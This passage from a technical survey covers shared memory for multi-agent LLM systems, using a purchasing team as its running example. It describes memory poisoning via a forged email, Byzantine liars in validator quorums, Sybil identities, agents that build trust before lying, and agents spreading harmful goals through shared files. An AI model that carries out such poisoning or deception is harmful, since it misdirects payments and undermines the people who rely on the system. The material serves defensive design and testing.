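Using the largest permitted quorum, $q = N - f$, in the first condition gives

$$2(N-f) - N > f, \quad \text{or} \quad N > 3f.$$

The smallest group that can tolerate $f$ liars therefore has $N = 3f + 1$ members, with a quorum of $q = 2f + 1$.

To tolerate one liar, the purchasing team needs four replicas and a quorum of three. Any two groups of three replicas share at least two members, and at most one of these is a liar. If the liar refuses to sign, the other three can still approve a change.

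Three replicas would not be enough. A quorum of three would let the liar block every change. With a quorum of two, the liar could sign 9020 with one honest replica and 7733 with the other, and both numbers would have valid certificates.

The payments agent also has to avoid using an old certificate, since a lying replica could present the genuine one for 4471 after the clerk has replaced that number. The overlap helps here too if a change counts as complete only when three replicas have stored its certificate, and the agent always waits for replies from three. At least one reply then comes from an honest replica that has the latest certificate, and the agent uses the certificate with the highest change number. The lying replica cannot forge one with a higher number because it lacks the signatures.

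The vote may also split, with two replicas signing each number. Full consensus protocols have rules for trying again in a new round. They assume that the network eventually delivers messages within some time limit, so a long outage can stop all changes.

### Replicating the store and judging the claim

The four replicas in this example run ordinary software. Each checks that the write has a valid signature, an authorized writer and a current version number. These checks are deterministic, so honest replicas in the same state reach the same answer. If they apply the same changes in the same order, their contents stay identical.

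Language models are not deterministic in this way, so an agent should run once, as with merging claims, and the replicas should vote on whether to store its output.

A team might instead ask several models to vote on whether a write is true. The votes are signed and counted in the same way, but each one is now a model's judgement. A replica can confirm that the clerk sent a write by checking the clerk's signature, whereas a model that confirms an account belongs to the supplier may follow every rule of the protocol and still be wrong.

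### The Honest Quorum Problem

He and Yu describe several AI validators that review a request to give a service account write access to a live system. They all receive the same request and evidence, respond in time and sign only once. Enough of them approve the request to form a quorum, but the change breaks a security boundary. He and Yu call this the Honest Quorum Problem, where "honest" means only that the validators follow the protocol.

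They add two quantities to the usual arithmetic. Let $e$ be the largest number of honest validators expected to approve the same false claim. Let $u$ be the largest number of honest validators expected to give no usable approval to a true claim, because they reject it, abstain or take too long. The three conditions are

$$q > f + e \quad \text{(validity)},$$

$$2q - N > f \quad \text{(agreement)},$$

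$$q \leq N - f - u \quad \text{(progress)}.$$

The first condition prevents liars and mistaken validators from certifying a false claim together. Mistaken validators do not affect the second condition, because they still sign only one value.

Suppose a committee has ten validators. One may lie, and one honest member may fail to give a usable vote. The quorum must be at least 6 for agreement and at most 8 for progress.

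| Honest validators who approve a false claim ($e$) | Quorums that meet all three conditions |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6, 7 or 8 |
| 5 | 7 or 8 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 | None |

With $e = 7$, the quorum must be at least 9 to keep out a false claim, but a true claim is guaranteed only 8 usable approvals.

A committee of four validators can fail even if an attacker controls only one of them. If two honest validators read the case note that quotes the forged email and believe it, they and the attacker can provide the three signatures needed to certify the thief's account. Raising the quorum to four would prevent this, but would also let the attacker block every change. Even with a quorum of three, the committee cannot certify a true claim if the attacker stays silent and one honest validator abstains.

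With one liar and three mistaken validators, He and Yu's conditions require only seven members, even allowing for one unusable vote, because mistaken validators cannot contribute to certifying two conflicting values. The more cautious approach of treating mistaken validators as liars and applying the classical formula to $f + e$ would require 13.

The smaller number is safe only if the estimates of $e$ and $u$ are right. He and Yu define each as a limit that the committee exceeds with no more than a chosen small probability, and propose estimating it from test cases with known answers. They give hypothetical figures but no measurements from real models. Large samples are essential, because a committee that makes no dangerous mistakes in 300 independent test cases could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The estimates may not hold if an attacker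 chooses the cases, and they can become outdated when a provider updates a model. He and Yu suggest that an estimate should typically expire after 30 days.

They also prove that counting votes alone can never be enough. The validators could see the same email and produce the same signatures whether account 6615 belongs to the supplier or to a thief. A rule based only on the votes must give the same answer in both cases. To do better, the team needs a reliable limit on false approvals or a way to check the claim itself, such as the clerk's phone call.

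### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

Adding validators may not solve the problem, because their errors may not be independent. If the errors were independent, and ten validators each wrongly approved a false claim 10% of the time, the chance that eight or more did so together would be about one in 2.7 million.

Validators that run copies of one model do not make independent errors. Suppose that in 2% of cases, something about the evidence misleads every copy in the same way. Whenever this happens, the copies approve the false claim together and form a quorum. If $C$ is this shared failure, then

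$$P(\text{false certificate}) \geq P(C) = 2\%.$$

The minimum stays at 2% whether the team runs ten copies or a thousand, because more copies can average out random errors but not an error they all share.

Using different models helps only if they fail on different cases. Models from rival companies may have learned from the same data, and the team may give them the same search tool or the same forged email. Software engineers met this problem decades ago, as He and Yu recall, when Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification could fail together. Measuring how often pairs of validators err together is not enough to predict how often larger groups will. Two committees can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but very different chances that eight members fail at once.

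He and Yu use invented numbers to compare two committees of seven, each with one possible liar. In a committee of identical models, up to five honest members might approve the same false claim and up to two might give no usable vote, so no quorum works. In a mixed committee, up to two honest members might approve the same false claim and up to one might give no usable vote, so a quorum of five works. Whether real mixed committees do this much better needs to be tested.

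### Experiments with agents that have to agree

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether language-model agents can reach agreement by talking to each other. In March, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (*Can AI Agents Agree?*, 2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to agree on a single number. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number and that number was one of their starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer a particular number.

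Even without liars, only 41.6% of runs succeeded. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Success fell from 46.6% for groups of four agents to 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Merely warning the agents that liars might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran each setup 25 times. Even one liar sharply reduced the success rate. Most failed runs hit the time limit, and few ended with a wrong result.

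The liars' instructions encouraged delay, so this result does not show that liars prefer delay to deception. The liars won if time ran out, and their prompt described voting to continue as "usually best". With four liars among twelve agents, reaching the two-thirds majority needed to stop took the votes of all eight honest agents if every liar voted to continue. The liars were also weaker than real attackers could be, since they had to send everyone the same message.

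These models are small, and today's best may do much better. But a few lines of code could solve the version without liars every time, by having each agent send its number once and then choose the lowest. Teams should leave this kind of agreement to a program and use models only where the decision needs judgement.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, May 2026) tested groups of agents on questions with known answers. Most groups had seven agents: four running a strong model, two running a weak one, and one liar. The liar sent poor answers taken from the weak model and claimed complete confidence in them.

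An earlier method, CP-WBFT, gives more weight to agents that report high confidence. Lee and colleagues proposed Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which each agent ignores such reports and judges the answers itself:

1. The agent answers the question and scores its own answer.
2. It receives the other agents' answers and scores those too.
3. Of the answers that score below its own, it discards up to three, starting with the lowest.
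4. It revises its answer using the rest, and the process repeats for six rounds.

The table shows how the strong agents' accuracy changed when every agent could talk to every other.

| Test and strong model | Liars | CP-WBFT, before → after | SAC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, GPT-4o mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Commonsense questions, GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 1 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
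| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

One liar with a false confidence score was enough to ruin CP-WBFT. SAC prevented most of the damage, but in four of the five tests the strong agents still finished slightly less accurate than they started. The discussion often improved the weak agents' accuracy, for example from 26% to 34% on MATH.

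On the HMMT-25 mathematics problems, all four honest agents began with the right answer to every question. Since they outnumbered the three liars, a majority vote before any discussion would have scored 100%. After six rounds of SAC, during which the liars had a chance to change honest agents' minds, the honest agents' majority was right 93.3% of the time.

SAC also depends on an agent's ability to recognise a good answer. An agent can check the steps of a mathematical solution, but a bank account number has no steps to check. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may also discard correct answers and keep its own wrong one. They tested only liars that repeat poor answers, and a persuasive liar might do more harm.

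### Fake identities

All the quorum formulas depend on the number of participants, so an attacker may try to gain influence by creating many false identities, which is known as a *Sybil attack*. This is a particular danger for teams of agents, because an agent that can start other agents may be able to produce new participants in seconds.

Suppose an attacker controls one of four validators and can register more, while the team raises its quorum according to the classical formula.

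| Fake validators added | Total | Quorum | Validators the attacker controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | The committee works as intended |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 | The attacker can block any change and, with one honest signature for each, certify two conflicting values |
| 6 | 10 | 7 | 7 | The attacker can certify anything alone |

Kleppmann's hash graph does not have this weakness, because its replicas converge regardless of how many participants are honest, though fake participants can still flood it with updates. The quorum needs a fixed list of validators, controlled by someone outside the vote. Public blockchains instead limit influence, for example by requiring computing work, but Dougal notes that this favours whoever has the most computing power. A company can keep the list itself, but it should also place the validators on separate machines under separate accounts,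 since an attacker who breaks into one machine gains every key stored there.

### The cost of many validators

Replicas that run ordinary checks can often approve a write in milliseconds. He and Yu estimate that a language model takes from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, and each additional validator means another model call. Discussion costs far more. With $n$ agents and $T$ rounds, SAC needs

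$$n(1 + 2T)$$

calls, because each agent answers once and then scores and revises in every round. Seven agents and six rounds require 91 calls for a single question. Each call also gets longer as the group grows, since every agent has more answers to read.

He and Yu suggest several ways to hide the delay. A system can do the work in an isolated copy while the validators deliberate, and hold back emails, payments and other outside effects until the validators approve them. It can also reuse an earlier approval for a routine request, as long as neither the evidence nor the rules have changed. A payment to a new bank account is not routine, so the payments agent would have to wait.

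Validators also need access to the evidence, which may require sending supplier records to several outside companies. For the bank account, the validators would add little protection because their models would all read the same forged email. Instead, the clerk can sign the result of the phone call to the supplier once, and each of the four replicas can check that signature without using a model.

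## Limiting what each writer's entries can change

The store has to limit what an entry can change, based on who wrote it and where its content came from. Without these limits, the forged email about a new bank account leads to a payment to the thief. The deceived intake agent replaces the supplier's current number, 9020, with the thief's, 7733, and the write passes version checks, agreement between replicas and signature checks.

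A *poisoned entry* is content that an attacker plants in a memory to mislead agents later. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe an email saying that a colleague's address has changed. An assistant agent saves the new address as a fact. When its user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker, who never had access to the agent or its memory. In tests of five agent designs with four models, the agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it altered their later behaviour about 60% of the time.

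Torres and colleagues sharply reduced the attack's success with a stricter policy on what to save and a screen that removes retrieved entries containing hidden instructions. But a false account number can contain no instructions and look exactly like a true one, so the shared memory also needs rules that work when nobody recognises that an entry is false.

### Five rules for changing trusted entries

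1. Authenticate the writer. The store identifies a writer by its credentials, not by a name in the text. This stops an outsider from writing as the clerk, but the deceived intake agent can still write as itself.
2. Set permissions for each entry. Only the clerk may replace an account number. The intake agent may add case notes and propose changes, so its attempt to replace 9020 fails.
3. Keep proposals apart from trusted entries. The store puts 7733 in a separate area, which the clerk can review and the payments agent cannot pay from. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agent memory, has a similar step for sharing entries: a model may nominate an entry, but only the owner's confirmation submits it. It also limits how many entries each identity can submit in a given period. A similar limit on proposals would keep a hijacked agent from burying the clerk in them.
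4. Label each entry with its origin, and keep the label on every copy and summary. If the research agent summarises the email in a supplier report, the report still counts as content from an outside email. *MAP-Graph* (2026) states the principle as "retrieval is not authorization". The payments agent may read the report without being allowed to pay the account it names.
5. Promote a proposal only after an independent check. The clerk phones the supplier on a number from the signed contract, not the one in the email.

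As with spending limits, the store has to enforce these rules in its own code. The fourth rule is the hardest to enforce, since agents constantly rewrite what they read.

### Origin-bound authority

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, June 2026) presents a detailed design for the last two rules. A monitor labels each entry on arrival by channel, as coming from the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an outside source. Content from an outside source may appear in an answer, but it cannot by itself determine a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings.

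Louck describes three ways an attacker might get rid of the label, and a defence against each:

- The agent rewrites the email as its own note. The note inherits the lowest trust level among its sources.
- A trusted tool repeats the content, as when the accounting tool prints a report that includes the number. The output inherits the lowest trust level among the tool's inputs.
- Several outside documents repeat the number. Repetition adds nothing, because only trusted sources count as confirmation.

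An outside value gains authority if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorizes the action. Sources count as independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and do not draw on the same data. The user's authorization covers a single action with a fixed payee and amount, so an agent cannot switch the account number after the clerk approves a payment.

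Louck checked the design with a program that explores every state a small model can reach. The model had three memory slots, up to two sessions and a threshold of two sources. In all 3,270 reachable states, an outside entry could cause a consequential action only with the required confirmation. A second machine-checked result shows that no single step can break this rule, and Louck extended that result by hand to any number of entries.

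The proof assumes that every label is correct on arrival. A compromised trusted tool breaks that assumption, so Louck requires two sources. In tests, an attacker who controlled one source never succeeded, while one who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three sources stopped the two-source attack.

Louck also compared defences on eight models. Without a defence, the attacker's action went ahead in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that disguised the content's origin. Scoring each entry's content stopped the direct attacks, but the disguised ones still succeeded 68% of the time. Following recorded links between entries lowered that rate to 47%. Origin-bound authority stopped all 768 attempts. That result follows from the rule, since the test supplied correct labels and the attackers could not obtain trusted confirmations. A more realistic test used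 Mem0, a memory product that rewrites what it stores. The labels remained intact after the rewriting, and none of the 96 attacks succeeded, whereas half succeeded without a defence.

Outside content still enters memory, so the rule does not reject useful writes. The drawback appears when an agent needs to act on that content. When Louck removed the option of confirmation by trusted sources, attacks still failed, but the agents' success on legitimate tasks fell from 96% to 77%. Restoring the option removed the loss. But a legitimate action without two confirming sources has to wait for a person, and Louck did not measure how often this would happen in practice.

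If a supplier really did change its account, the purchasing team would usually have to wait for the clerk to authorize the payment, because the company's supplier register would still list the old number and perhaps only the bank could confirm the new one. The rule also does not check whether a trusted value is current. If the supplier has closed account 4471, the payments agent can still pay it, because that number came from a trusted source.

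Louck's design covers one agent's memory, and labels are harder to maintain when agents share memory. If the intake agent sends an account number directly to the payments agent, the store cannot label the message. The store may also miss some of the inputs behind a note, as it can when tracing dependencies. It could treat everything the intake agent writes after reading an email as outside content, but that agent reads email all day, so almost all of its work would need confirmation before anyone could act on it.

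### Scoring an entry by its effect on searches

EquiMem is a system for agents that debate a question and share a memory. One agent proposes an entry and the others act as auditors. Meng, Narvekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *EQUIMEM* that voting would fail because auditors may approve entries without checking them, collude with the proposer or block true entries. EquiMem therefore measures how the new entry would change the results of the auditors' searches, and ignores votes and stated confidence.

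For a memory that agents search by similarity of meaning, the score works as follows:

1. Density. EquiMem counts the stored entries that are close in meaning to the new one. If this count is $r$ and the running average is $\bar r$, the density score is $\rho_d = 1 - r/\bar r$. Many neighbours lower the score, because the entry would appear in many searches.
2. Disruption. EquiMem picks one pending search from each auditor at random and compares the results with and without the new entry. The distance $d_i$ is 0 if auditor $i$'s results stay the same and 1 if they change completely.
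3. Credibility. Each auditor has a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. It falls when the auditor submits an invalid search, such as an empty one, and recovers when the auditor submits valid ones.
4. Combination. With $n$ auditors, the alignment score and the total score are

$$\rho_a = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i d_i, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\rho_d\,\rho_a}.$$

The system adds the entry to the memory if its score $\rho$ is at least the median score of recently accepted entries. Accepted entries with lower scores are also less likely to appear in later searches.

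The density formula seems incomplete. It gives zero to an entry with an average number of neighbours and a negative score to one with more. Yet in a worked example, an entry with 1.42 times the average gets 0.31, so the software must adjust the value in a way the formula doesn't show.

Meng and colleagues tested EquiMem on groups of six agents, all running a small model. With one adversarial agent, performance stayed within 2–5% of its level without an attack. With three, it stayed within 9–16%, whereas it fell by 19–35% under two other defences, a model that judged each entry and a filter for improbable wording. EquiMem made no extra model calls and added 3.2–3.7% to the running time, while the model judge added 52–60%.

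The tasks included answering questions, doing simulated household chores and shopping online. The results show that EquiMem can protect a memory that is already mostly right, but not whether it would accept a correction to an error in that memory.

One of the worked examples suggests that it often would not. The memory records that Alice moved to Boston, and an agent proposes that she works in San Francisco. The new entry displaces the Boston entry from the top of an auditor's search results, and the alignment score falls to 0.26. With a density score of 0.61, the total is

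$$\sqrt{0.61 \times 0.26} = 0.40,$$

which is below the threshold of 0.51. EquiMem is right to reject the entry, because the agent guessed the city. But suppose Alice really had moved to San Francisco. The same sentence would have the same neighbours, change the same searches and score 0.40 again. Nothing in the score distinguishes the two cases.

A true but surprising correction can pass if none of the sampled searches concerns the fact it corrects. It is most likely to fail when other agents are searching for that fact, which is when they most need the correction. For example, the clerk's change from 4471 to 9020 could fail while the payments agent is preparing a transfer.

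Meng and colleagues prove that their method improves the memory's "integrity", but this does not solve the problem because they define integrity using the score itself, which measures how well an entry fits what the memory already holds. They also assume that a correct entry does not disrupt searches, but an entry that corrects an error has to disrupt them.

False entries can also pass. In another example, four of five auditors wrongly place Alice's new job in New York, and the false entry scores 0.70. When the memory is nearly empty, even an incorrect entry can get a perfect score. EquiMem is therefore better suited to research notes, which should usually agree with each other, than to account numbers. If the team used it for both, the clerk's confirmed corrections would need to bypass the score.

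### Judging writers, sharing and search results

A store can also restrict agents based on their record. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives each agent a trust score and blocks its writes and deletions if the score falls below 0.3. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each entry when an agent writes or retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent reuses it. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) looks for suspicious patterns among entries that a search returns together.

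| System | Attack tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperLocalMemory | One of ten simulated agents writes false entries | The honest agents' trust scores | The attacker ended at 0.048 and honest agents at 0.946 |
| MAPLE-Guard | Three of eight agents plant entries, unaware of the guard | The same risk score, used only at retrieval | Task success of 88.4% instead of 65.0% |
| MemShield | At least two of four retrieved entries are false and share writers, times and contexts | A model that judges each entry separately | Detected 99% of poisoned batches instead of 38% |

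These results measure different things, so they do not show which system is best. Bhardwaj's test, for example, reports trust scores, not how much harm the system prevented.

MAPLE-Guard's results support checking entries before agents share them. In a separate test, removing the check between private and shared memory lowered task success from 73.6% to 60.0%, a larger drop than removing any other check caused, probably because a shared entry can mislead the whole team.

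But the full guard also used the benchmark's correct answers to learn which memories had led to success. In the main comparison, removing that feedback lowered task success from 88.4% to 67.7%. In real use, a purchasing team might not learn that an account number was false until the supplier complained about a missing payment.

Xiong and colleagues also found that, on one set of attacks, task success was 60.5% with PIGuard, a detector of hidden instructions, and 33.3% with MAPLE-Guard. On a test of long-term memory, task success was 69.6% with both, 55.4% with PIGuard alone and 42.3% with MAPLE-Guard alone. Without any attack, MAPLE-Guard changed task success by between −1.5 and +7.0 percentage points.

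MemShield looks for entries that share a writer, arrive close together or come from the same context. In one example, a single writer added three versions of the same false claim within four seconds, and MemShield detected this without calling a model. When attackers hid all three signs, its detection rate fell to 47%. Deshmukh and colleagues exclude attacks with a single false entry, such as a false bank account in one email, because MemShield would have no pattern to detect.

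MemShield also flagged 9.6% of clean batches. A clerk who adds several notes about one supplier after a phone call could produce the same pattern as an attacker.

### Earning trust before lying

A writer can behave well until it is trusted, then exploit that trust to add false entries. Bhardwaj simulated an agent that performed 100 normal operations before it began writing contradictory entries. Its trust score ended at 0.249, below the blocking threshold, while honest agents ended at 0.902. The results do not show how many false entries the agent had stored before its score fell low enough for the system to block it.

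The system's published rule allows an estimate. Trust starts at 1, and after $n$ earlier signals about an agent's behaviour, the next one changes it by

$$\frac{\delta}{1 + 0.01n},$$

where $\delta = -0.02$ for a contradictory write. A new agent would need about 42 such writes to fall below 0.3. After 100 good signals it would need about 84, assuming that trust cannot exceed 1. The simulation used a different formula, so these numbers apply only to the published rule.

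The thief needs only one false account number. Writing it would lower the trusted intake agent's score from 1.00 to 0.99, and only if the system noticed the contradiction. The Conflict Resolution Tracer's evidence score has a similar weakness because it includes the writer's track record. A good record might justify reviewing an agent's proposals sooner, but it should not let the agent skip the clerk's check.

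*Where Reliability Lives* (2026) tested the effect of trust by giving simulated agents the same false statement from an outside source. Agents that trusted the source made between 838 and 963 futile attempts per run to act on the statement. Agents without a trust check made about as many, and those that distrusted the source made none. A separate authority kept the false statement out of the simulation's accepted history. The clerk's check serves the same purpose for account numbers, however much the agents trust the email.

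Trust systems also need a rule for when a flagged agent can be trusted again. In simulations from *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), other agents mostly avoided a flagged agent, so the evidence against it lost weight as it aged. They then started using the agent again, and the system had to flag it again. The ratings also failed suddenly once honest raters lost their majority. The purchasing team could avoid the repeated flagging by keeping a hijacked agent blocked until a person restores its access. The agent's earlier entries would still be in the store, and someone would have to trace and remove their effects.

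### When strict rules block the truth

Rules that block repeated false claims can also block true ones. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) limits how much trust a claim can gain according to the channel it came through. If a channel's trust is 0.5 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, no number of false claims through it can replace an established belief. The protection fails above about 0.55. If email's trust were 0.5 or less, a supplier could email its real new account number 50 times without replacing the old one.

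Stricter rules are not always safer. Louck tested a version of link tracking that blocked any action whose supporting information had an unclear history. It blocked every legitimate action that relied on such information, but allowed 74% of attacks in which a trusted tool repeated the attacker's content.

EquiMem's version for memories made of linked facts has a similar problem with unfamiliar wording. In one example, it rejected the true statement that an apple was "inside" a fridge because the memory used "located in". The rejection did no harm because the memory already held that fact. The clerk's correction to a bank account would be new information, so rejecting it could send money to the wrong account.

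The purchasing team can reduce this risk by letting untrusted writers pause a payment but not redirect it. When the intake agent proposes a new account number, the store keeps the old one but holds payments to that supplier until the clerk has checked the new one. A hijacked agent could abuse this with repeated proposals, so the store should limit how many holds each writer can create and let the clerk suspend any writer that does this. A second person should be able to approve changes when the clerk is away.

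The team should also record how many rejected proposals turn out to be true and how long correct ones wait to be accepted. Otherwise, a store that rejected every proposal would appear perfect at preventing fraud.

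## Testing a shared memory and repairing it

A team can test its store's protections by introducing faults deliberately and observing the effects, a practice called *fault injection*. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use. The purchasing team should run these tests on a copy of its store, with a simulated bank and mail server, so that no real money moves.

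### Injecting one fault at a time

1. Write a script of reads and writes for all five members, and list the correct final value of every entry.
2. Run the script without faults. Save the store, its log and all outgoing payments and emails.
3. Run the same script again with a single fault.
4. Let the replicas exchange all their writes, then compare the result with the fault-free run and with the list of correct values. The list matters because both runs may end with the same false value.
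5. Repeat the test with live agents, many times, since a model may act differently in each run.

Existing tools cover only part of this testing. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that saves matched runs with and without a fault in messages, model calls or tool calls, but it leaves memory faults for later work. To test those, the team could put a small program between its agents and the memory store to delay, repeat or alter writes.

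*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) places a similar program between agents and their tools. The program injects permanent, temporary or intermittent faults, and a fixed seed makes each schedule of faults repeatable. In 1,350 runs with two models, the larger model did not keep a higher share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, so teams can't count on a bigger model to cope better with faults.

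Besides lost updates and wrong overwrites, the team should track three measures:

- *Contradictions left standing* are active entries that cannot all be true, counted after the replicas have exchanged everything.
- *Correct writes refused* are true, authorized writes that the store never accepted, even after retries.
- *Time to detection* runs from the bad write to the first alert or hold. The team should also count the actions that relied on the write in between, and list undetected faults separately so that they don't drop out of the average.

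| Fault | How to inject it | What to measure | What a user notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed or reordered writes | Hold back the clerk's change from 4471 to 9020, but deliver the later note "pay the invoice" | Lost updates; payments based on stale reads | The clerk sees 9020, but the money goes to 4471 |
| Skewed clock | Set the intake agent's clock ten minutes fast | Lost updates; wrong overwrites | The clerk saves a correction and the old number comes back |
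| Duplicate delivery | Send "subtract 4,000 for order 812" twice | Gap between the budget and the actual orders; correct writes refused | The store refuses an order the team can afford |
| Crash halfway through an update | Stop the accounting tool after it posts an invoice but before it reduces the budget | Contradictions left standing; time to detection | The team overspends while the budget looks healthy |
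| Honest falsehood | Have the research agent approve the wrong one of two companies with similar names | Time to detection; number of entries that repeat the mistake | An order goes to a company nobody chose |
| Lying writer | Have the intake agent write a thief's account number after every correction, using valid credentials | Wrong overwrites; correct writes refused | The clerk's corrections keep disappearing |
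| Lying replica | Show the clerk 9020 and the payments agent 7733 under one version number | Contradictions left standing; time to detection | Two members read the same entry and report different numbers |

False entries written in good faith are easy to leave out of a test because they cause no error or conflict. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) points out that a store can become contaminated without an attacker, and that defences designed for attackers do not limit this contamination.

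The team should keep a permanent test for every fault it finds. Khan reproduced the vanishing to-do lists in deer-flow by running the project's own test for that bug. To practise diagnosis, the team can use *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which provides 275 recorded runs covering ten types of fault, with matching fault-free runs.

### What a task score misses

Suppose the test task is to pay for order 812. The payments agent reads the correct account, 9020, and keeps it in its context. A fault then changes the stored number to 7733, which is a thief's account. The agent pays 9020 and passes the test, but the next agent to read the entry will pay 7733. A test that checks only whether the task was completed correctly would miss the changed entry.

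Combining many checks into one score can also hide failures. Ding and colleagues ran seven setups through nine fault patterns, including deletion requests, revoked permissions and false tool output. Fifteen of their checks required a setup to do something, such as record a deletion or report a revoked permission. Another 41 required it to avoid something, such as revealing a deleted value. A setup with no memory passed none of the 15 and all of the 41, yet it scored 84% across all 92 checks in the pilot.

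The three setups that stored the full text of events scored 90% overall but passed only 7 of the 15 required actions. The two that extracted facts from the text passed 3 and 4. A reference program that applied the rules directly passed all 15, so the requirements were achievable. The five ordinary memory setups all used the same small model, so these results are weak evidence about memory products in general.

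### MemClaw

Margalit and colleagues evaluated MemClaw, a live memory service for groups of agents, with a test program called ArgusFleet. Three of the five authors work for MemClaw's maker, Caura.ai, and the team acknowledges that it was evaluating its own service. The team published its logs and reported several failures, but did not compare MemClaw with another product.

One experiment tested whether MemClaw could trace an entry to its origins. The researchers wrote 50 chains of four entries, each naming the entry before it. ArgusFleet rebuilt all 50 chains with the correct writers, taking a median of 0.29 seconds per step. Earlier runs had lost some chains because MemClaw rejects more than ten writes a second, so the final run was kept to eight. The test program always named its sources, so the result shows that MemClaw preserves the links it receives, but not that working agents would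 supply them.

Another experiment found a gap in access checks. An agent needs trust level 2 to read entries from another group, but on 30 May 2026 an agent with level 1 fetched one by giving its identifier. The code for reads by identifier checked only which customer the agent belonged to. Caura.ai fixed this the next day, and MemClaw then refused all 36 such reads in a new test. Searches by content use different code. In the original test, searches limited to one group still returned another group's entries in 72 of 164 attempts. A team therefore has to test every way an agent can read an entry.

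The contradiction experiment used 200 pairs of conflicting writes, such as two different regions for the same server.

| Result | Count |
|---|---|
| Writes rejected by the duplicate filter | 206 of 400 |
| Pairs in which MemClaw accepted both writes | 90 of 200 |
| Contradictions resolved in those pairs | 90 of 90 |
| Contradictions resolved overall | 98 of 200 |

The conflict detector worked whenever both writes reached it. But MemClaw first ran a filter that rejects near-duplicates, which could block a conflicting write because "the region is A" looks almost the same as "the region is B". The eight extra resolutions occurred because each fact appeared in two pairs, so a write from one pair could replace a write from the other.

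In the purchasing team's store, such a filter could reject the clerk's correction to 9020 as a copy of the entry for 4471. The 206 rejections probably overstate the problem, because some came from repetitive test text and the researchers could not separate the two causes. When a write states a subject, a property and a value, they recommend either checking for contradictions first or making the filter less strict.

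An earlier version of this experiment found no resolved contradictions. It checked for them in MemClaw's reply to each write, but the detector runs afterwards and can take about six seconds. It also used a property that the detector did not check. To measure time to detection, a test has to keep rereading the entry after the write.

### When the model gets the blame

The effects of a false memory entry can look like a fault in the model. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) planted fake company policy documents in a memory shared by three agents. The agents followed the documents and put prohibited personal identifiers in their reports. If a company responds by retraining the model, the documents stay in the memory and the violations return.

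The researchers applied three published methods for finding a cause in an agent's logs to 64 of these failures. One method attributed all 64 to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. The paper's abstract reports only the first result. Logs of the agents' behaviour may not show whether the model or the memory was at fault, because a faulty model with a clean memory could produce the same logs.

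Changing the memory and running the task again provides better evidence. Ahad and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Run the task several times and confirm that the failure occurs in most runs.
2. Remove one entry, starting with those that agents retrieve most often, and repeat the runs.
3. If the failure stops, report that entry as the cause. Otherwise restore it and remove the next one.

The method found the planted entry in 21 of the 24 cases where the failure could be reproduced. In the other three, the model kept including identifiers after the entry was gone, apparently because of other clinical text in the memory. The method raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases, but with so few cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 20%.

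Removing one entry at a time can fail when the store contains copies. If the research agent has repeated a false account number in a summary, deleting either the original entry or the summary leaves the number in the store. The team should therefore remove an entry together with everything derived from it. It should also run the test with payments disabled.

### Bias that spreads through memory

False facts and bad habits can also pass from one agent to another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists messages, shared stores and data passed to tools as possible routes. In one study it describes, some agents with harmful goals passed those goals on through shared files after researchers disabled their memory. A test that covers only the official memory would miss transfers like these.

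In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tested whether a preference could spread this way. A biased grader selected one agent's longest answers, and a second agent then worked with those answers in its memory. Liu measured the distance between the second agent's behaviour and that of an agent with a clean memory, where 0 means no difference.

| Model | Preference for long answers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
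| DeepSeek V4-Chat | Original answers in memory | 13.18 |
| DeepSeek V4-Chat | Summaries in memory | 2.03 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Original answers in memory | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (one run) | Original answers in memory | 0 |

The results of this study are much narrower than Ding and colleagues suggest when they cite it as evidence that graders' bias spreads to later agents with no safe level of contamination. Only the oldest model showed the effect, and a preference for citing authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The lowest contamination tested was 20% of memories, so a safe level below that remains possible. The size of the effect is also hard to interpret, because Liu defines graders' scores as lying between 0 and 1, and the distance between two sets of scores could not exceed 1.

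The experiment is still a useful model for the purchasing team, which could plant a false belief in one agent's notes and compare how a new agent behaves with and without those notes.

### Repairing a false account number

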